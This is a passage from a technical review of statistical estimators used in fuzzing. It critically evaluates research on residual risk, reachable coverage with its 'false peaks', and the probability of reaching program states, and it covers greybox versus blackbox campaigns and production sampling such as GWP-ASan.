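For SQLite, a tester relying on Good–Turing would fuzz for almost six hours when six minutes was enough. For libpng at the lowest threshold, a tester using either estimator would fuzz for nearly twice as long as necessary. By then few singletons are left, and each tends to come from a different input, so counting inputs gives the same answer as counting blocks. One libpng campaign had nine singletons from nine inputs after six hours, and only one later input reached new code. The abstract's claim that the new estimator wastes one-seventh as much time fits the median relative errors, which are 0.17 for the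 new estimator and 1.27 for Good–Turing. Those medians leave out the network library libpcap, on which both estimators did badly.

Bugs are a harder test for the estimator than blocks. On the four programs with bugs to find, its relative error was smaller than Good–Turing's by factors of roughly 3, 10, 11 and 20. The abstract's figure of one to two orders of magnitude is generous. The test was small, with five campaigns per program and an average of four to six distinct crashes in each.

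If the new estimator's relative errors of 38 to 348 held elsewhere, a certifier who set a threshold of 10⁻⁶ would in effect require a true risk between about 3·10⁻⁸ and 3·10⁻⁹. The bound would be safe, but meeting the threshold would take more fuzzing than reaching a true risk of 10⁻⁶.

### The new estimator in greybox campaigns

Lee and Böhme also ran greybox campaigns on the eight FuzzBench programs, comparing Reset, Mean Local and a version of Mean Local that counts inputs instead of blocks. On average, Reset's estimates were too low by 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,600. Estimates were too high by 1.85 orders of magnitude with the original Mean Local and by 1.5 with the version that counts inputs, a factor of about 33.

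The new version helped most on SQLite, where the original's average estimate was above 4 and the new one was off by a factor of about two. On zlib, counting inputs made no difference, and both versions gave estimates that were too high by a factor of about 600. Lee and Böhme blame this error on frequent new seeds that the fuzzer has not yet mutated, like seed C in the example.

The ranking depends on how error is measured. Reset had the smallest absolute error on all eight programs because its estimates were close to zero and the true probabilities were small. That doesn't make it a good choice for deciding when to stop fuzzing.

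There is also a problem with the true values in this comparison. For a blackbox fuzzer, it is sound to count how many of the next $n$ inputs run code that the first $n$ did not. But a greybox fuzzer keeps the first input that reaches a new block and mutates it, so the count also includes every mutant that executes the same block. Lee and Böhme describe the greybox evaluation as similar to the blackbox one, and they appear from their numbers to have used the same count. For zlib, the average true value was 0.0036 per input. At the speed of the blackbox campaigns, about 7,000 inputs a second, that would mean more than two million discoveries a day in a program with 1,775 blocks.

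The reference value is therefore probably well above the chance that the next input finds something new. If the comparison used that chance instead, Reset would look less bad and Mean Local would look worse.

To get a defensible estimate, a tester could switch off the feedback at the end of a greybox campaign and generate a final batch of inputs from the seeds collected so far. The probability of generating any given input would then stay fixed, so the blackbox estimators would apply. The estimate would cover an attacker who fuzzes from the same seeds with feedback off, but not one who leaves it on.

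## Estimating how much of a program testing can reach

The roadmap's question about effectiveness is how many bugs a fuzzer could ever find in a program. The answer depends on reachable coverage, the number of coverage elements the fuzzer would execute if it ran forever, because a fuzzer can find bugs only in code it can execute. Reachable coverage varies with the fuzzing tool, its starting inputs and its harness, which is the code that passes each input to the program.

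A developer may instead want to know how likely an execution is to reach a particular place in the program, such as a line that crashes. This reaching probability depends on the workload.

As in the 64-bit example, very rare code hardly affects the probabilities a tester would report, but it counts in full towards reachable coverage.

### Why no tool can give an exact count

In general, nobody can compute reachable coverage exactly, because doing so would also determine whether the program is correct. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains the connection using assertions, which are conditions that programmers write into code because they expect them always to hold. A tool can replace each assertion with a branch that leads to a failure statement when the condition is false. Deciding whether any failure statement is reachable then means deciding whether any assertion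 can fail. This is software verification, which is undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, can only approximate how much of a program is reachable. OSS-Fuzz uses one called Fuzz Introspector, which maps the possible calls between functions. Liyanage and colleagues compared its reports with actual coverage in 138 projects. In most projects, the fuzzers had executed more functions than the tool listed as reachable, and in most, about 30% or more of the listed functions had never run.

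The team considers the 30% figure unrealistic because coverage had not grown in 72% of the projects over the previous five months. This is weak evidence, because OSS-Fuzz had been running for about five years and the team's own data suggest that coverage grows roughly with the logarithm of time. At that rate, five more months would add little even if much reachable code remained.

Those data come from week-long campaigns with 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which took more than a century of computing time. Coverage levelled off in only one program, the JSON library JsonCpp. In most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time covered about as many new branches as the previous one. Such a curve looks flat on a linear time axis, because repeating the gain made between hours 1 and 10 takes another 90 hours. The team notes that a campaign starting from inputs collected over years might level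 off.

### False peaks

If fuzzing for longer doesn't reveal the total, the species estimators might. STADS had tested only Chao's formula. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators, including two "jackknife" formulas:

$$\hat S_{\text{JK1}} = S(n)+f_1, \qquad \hat S_{\text{JK2}} = S(n)+2f_1-f_2$$

The idea is to measure how much coverage falls when one input is left out. Removing an input loses only its singletons, so the average loss is $f_1/n$. If the number of missing species shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, this loss implies that about $f_1$ species are still missing. In the earlier example, with 980 paths, 20 singletons and 10 doubletons, the first formula gives 1,000 paths, as Chao's does, and the second gives 1,010.

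The team first tested the estimators on five small programs with 63 to 228 basic blocks each (a basic block is a stretch of code without branches). After an initial period, six of the seven estimators were within 15% of the true total on average, and their estimates were usually too high. The jackknife formulas did best overall.

The "true total" was the coverage at which AFL++ had plateaued by a million inputs. More than 990 campaigns per program make that total credible but not certain. In two of the programs, coverage had earlier stayed flat while the number of inputs grew tenfold or more, then risen again.

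The team then ran thirty week-long AFL++ campaigns on each of six real programs. The table shows average numbers of basic blocks, with the count from a static analysis tool called SVF for comparison:

| Program | Covered after a day | Seven estimates of the total after a day | Covered after a week | Reachable according to SVF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 | 8,850 |
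| FreeType | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 | 1,512 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 | 700 |
| JasPer | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 | 13,712 |
| JsonCpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 | 2,454 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 | 11,215 |

For five of the six programs, all seven estimates of the total were lower than the coverage the fuzzer had reached by the end of the week. The team calls these low estimates "false peaks", after the mountaineering term for a point that looks like the summit until the climber reaches it. The clearest warning is JsonCpp, where every estimate equalled the current coverage after a day, so a tester would have concluded that the campaign was complete.

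SVF was no better. Its count is supposed to be an upper bound, but for ffmpeg and FreeType it was less than half the number of blocks AFL++ reached. On the five small programs it overcounted, treating every block as reachable, including 124 blocks in one program that AFL++ never executed. Liyanage and colleagues recommend using static analysis for an upper bound and estimation for a lower bound, but for ffmpeg the upper bound would be below the lower one.

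The logarithmic growth helps to explain the false peaks. Suppose a blackbox campaign's coverage follows

$$S(n) = a + b\ln n$$

The next input then adds $b/n$ new elements on average. Good–Turing estimates this average as $f_1/n$, so $f_1$ is about $b$, and the first jackknife formula puts the total at $S(n)+b$. Chao's formula gives the same total, because $f_2$ is about $b/2$. If coverage keeps growing in this way, the campaign will reach that total when it is $e$, or about 2.7, times its current length. A tester who calculates the estimated maximum after one day will therefore see the fuzzer pass it on the third day.

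The team showed by resampling that adaptive bias can't be the whole explanation. They treated the blocks found in a week as the complete set, gave each a fixed probability based on how often inputs had executed it, and simulated new campaigns from those probabilities. The total was known and the probabilities never changed, but the estimators still predicted false peaks early on. Their estimates came within 3% of the total only once the simulated campaign reached about a tenth of the length needed to find every block.

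If finding everything took 30 days, the jackknife estimates would be good after about three. That would save a lot of fuzzing if the tester knew when the estimates had become good, but the tester could not tell this from the estimates themselves.

### Further tests, and a dispute about the direction of error

A group at the University of Sydney, which Liyanage has since joined, is trying to test the estimators on large programs where the amount of reachable code is known. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose generating these programs from random grammars, which are sets of rules that define valid inputs. They turn each grammar into a parser, a program that reads such inputs. The grammar determines which parts of the parser are reachable, and the researchers can add unreachable code so that an estimator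 can't score well by always estimating that all the code is reachable.

The group plans to run 100 campaigns on each of 100 parsers, which average 100,000 lines. Testers often record coverage per time interval instead of per input, so for real programs the group plans to check that changing the interval from 15 minutes to an hour does not significantly change the estimated total.

This is a registered report, which sets out a study before the researchers have results, so it contains no evidence yet about accuracy. The same is true of the group's 2026 workshop paper, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. In it, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues propose running AFL++ with and without coverage feedback to see whether the two sets of estimates converge. They also point out that generated parsers reproduce the control flow of real programs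 but not their constraints on data, so such a parser would not contain the 64-bit check from the earlier example unless someone added it.

The workshop paper focuses on a stopping rule from Liyanage's doctoral thesis, which says that fuzzing should continue until there are as many doubletons as singletons, and that the estimate should be trusted only then. The rule works if all species are equally likely. In that case, the two counts become equal when each species has turned up twice on average, and by then there are only half as many unseen species as singletons. The rule also has some appeal for real programs, because there are twice as many singletons as doubletons during logarithmic growth, so equal numbers suggest that the curve has started to flatten.

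However, the 2023 data already contain an apparent counterexample. The two jackknife formulas differ by $f_1-f_2$, so we can calculate both counts from the published averages. After three hours, the readelf campaigns had about 61 singletons and 89 doubletons. According to the rule, at most about 61 blocks should have remained, but the fuzzer covered another 625 by the end of the week. After a day, singletons outnumbered doubletons again. These are averages over thirty campaigns, and individual campaigns may have behaved differently, but a tester who stopped when doubletons first outnumbered singletons could have stopped far too early.

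The group's third paper does report results. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) fitted six families of probability distribution to data from seven benchmark programs. The Zipf–Mandelbrot distribution, in which a few items are very common and many are rare, fitted best on all three statistical measures, but its estimates of reachable coverage were no more accurate than those of the existing estimators. This makes sense because fit is measured on the species a campaign has found, while the total also depends on those it hasn't found.

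This paper describes existing estimators as often too high, whereas the 2023 study and the workshop paper describe them as too low. Both can be right because the direction of the error changes during a campaign. On the small programs, the estimates started too low, became too high as coverage approached its maximum, and then converged to the correct value. Estimates can also be far too high at the beginning. For JasPer, an image library, Chao's formula gave an estimate of 11,213 blocks after 15 minutes, but only 4,585 after a week.

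A longer campaign can show that an estimate of reachable code was too low, but not that it was too high, because an even longer campaign might cover the missing blocks. If researchers treat the coverage at the end of a campaign as the true total, they will count any higher estimate as an overestimate, even though it may be correct.

### The probability of reaching one state

The probability of reaching a program state is easier to estimate when the state is common. A tester can run the program on random inputs from the workload and use the proportion of runs that reach the state as the estimate. If no run reaches it, the estimate is zero, which would be dangerous for a crash that can happen.

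Lee and Böhme (2023), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, first consider Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant $\alpha$ to the counts. If $c$ of $n$ executions reach the state, the estimate is

$$\frac{c+\alpha}{n+2\alpha}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 2, so a state that a million executions never reach gets a probability of about 2·10⁻⁶. The older zero-failure bound gives a similar value, 3·10⁻⁶. Each method gives all unreached states the same value.

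Their structure-aware estimator uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of which statements can follow which, to distinguish between unreached states. It finds the last state on the way to the target that some execution reached, then multiplies the probability of reaching that state by the estimated probability of each remaining step.

Suppose that all of 1,000 executions reach state A and three reach state B, and that none continues to A's successor or B's successor. The estimates are

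$$P(\text{after A}) = 1 \times \frac{2}{1004} \approx 0.0020, \qquad P(\text{after B}) = 0.003 \times \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.0009$$

The paper prints 0.0006 for the second because it divides by 10 instead of 7, but the ranking is the same. Three failures to continue from B are little evidence that the next step is hard, but the state after B still gets the lower estimate because so few executions reach B. For states further away, the estimator treats each branch as equally likely and adds up the results for all paths to the target.

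In the 64-bit example, this method has an advantage over species estimators because the control-flow graph shows that the untested branch exists. The estimated probability of reaching that branch would still be far too high, at about 2·10⁻⁶ after a million inputs instead of 5·10⁻²⁰. The method also assigns a positive probability to branches that no input can take.

Lee and Böhme compared Laplace smoothing with two tools that analyse a program's code to calculate the probability of reaching a target. Probabilistic Symbolic Execution (PSE) works out the conditions for each path to the target and counts the inputs that satisfy them. PReach estimates the probability of each branch separately and combines the estimates. Lee and Böhme excluded the simplest programs in the benchmark, leaving 32 Java programs that averaged 35 lines. They counted Laplace smoothing as successful on all 32, PSE on 15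 and PReach on 17.

The perfect score depends on how success is defined. In the program assert3, an assertion fails only if an integer is exactly 1,000, which has a probability of 1/2³², or about 2.3·10⁻¹⁰. The Laplace estimate was 10⁻⁶, more than 4,000 times too high, and it was the same for assertions that are impossible to reach. The paper's stated criterion, an error of at most 1% on a logarithmic scale, would make the assert3 estimate a failure. PReach's estimate for assert3 was correct, and PSE's was off by a factor of two.

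In 12 of the 32 programs the true probability is zero or close to it, and Laplace gave 10⁻⁶ for all of them. The paper's results look quite different when these programs are separated from the rest:

| | Laplace | PSE | PReach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Successes on the 20 programs with larger probabilities | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Successes on the 12 with probabilities at or near zero | 12 (all 10⁻⁶) | 11 | 7 |

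Sampling is clearly better for states that executions reach reasonably often, while reading the code can be much better for very rare ones. Sampling also works when the code is unavailable. When Lee and Böhme replaced the constant 3 in one program with a call to an external script that returns 3, both tools that read the code gave a probability of 0.25 for an assertion that can never fail, but the sampling estimate did not change.

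They tested the structure-aware estimator on hard-to-reach statements in ten larger programs. The sample was a tenth of the size needed to reach the target once on average. The average error was 0.91 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 8) for the structure-aware estimator, 1.28 (about 19) for Laplace and 2.41 (about 260) for Good–Turing.

The Laplace result follows almost entirely from the design of the test. If the true probability is $p$ and the sample size is $0.1/p$, a target that no execution reaches gets an estimate of about $2/n$, or $20p$, which is an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude for any program. Any method that usually gives lower estimates than Laplace will tend to do better here, as the structure-aware estimator does. A more demanding test would check whether the estimator ranks several unreached states in the right order.

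The reference probabilities are also uncertain. Lee and Böhme calculated them from greybox campaigns at the moment each campaign first reached the target. Stopping the count at the first success tends to inflate the estimated probability of a rare event.

### Sampling what users do

All these probabilities depend on where the executions come from. In most work on fuzzing, a fuzzer generates them, and its inputs may look nothing like those of the program's users. In *Statistical Reasoning About Programs*, Böhme (2022) proposes sampling executions in production instead, on the machines where people use the software. The estimates would then describe the program under its operational distribution, which is the probabilities of its executions in real use.

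Google already does something like this with GWP-ASan, which looks for bugs by checking a tiny random sample of memory operations in Chrome, on Android phones and in Google's server software. In 18 months it found more than 140 bugs in Chrome and more than 2,000 in other Google products. Böhme suggests applying Good–Turing to such data to estimate the chance of discovering another bug, and species estimators to estimate the total number of bugs.

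This takes very many executions. If a bug occurs in one execution in a million and the tool checks one in 100,000, it will catch the bug about once in 100 billion executions. A million devices that each run the program 1,000 times a day would need about 100 days to run that many. A manufacturer with a few hundred medical devices in hospitals could not rely on such a low sampling rate.

Real use also changes from day to day, so the samples may not be IID, and Böhme suggests treating them as a time series. Ordinary use doesn't represent attackers either, because they look for inputs that ordinary users almost never produce. An assessor of a medical device could use a sample from hospitals to estimate how often patients are likely to encounter a fault, but would still need a fuzzer to estimate security.
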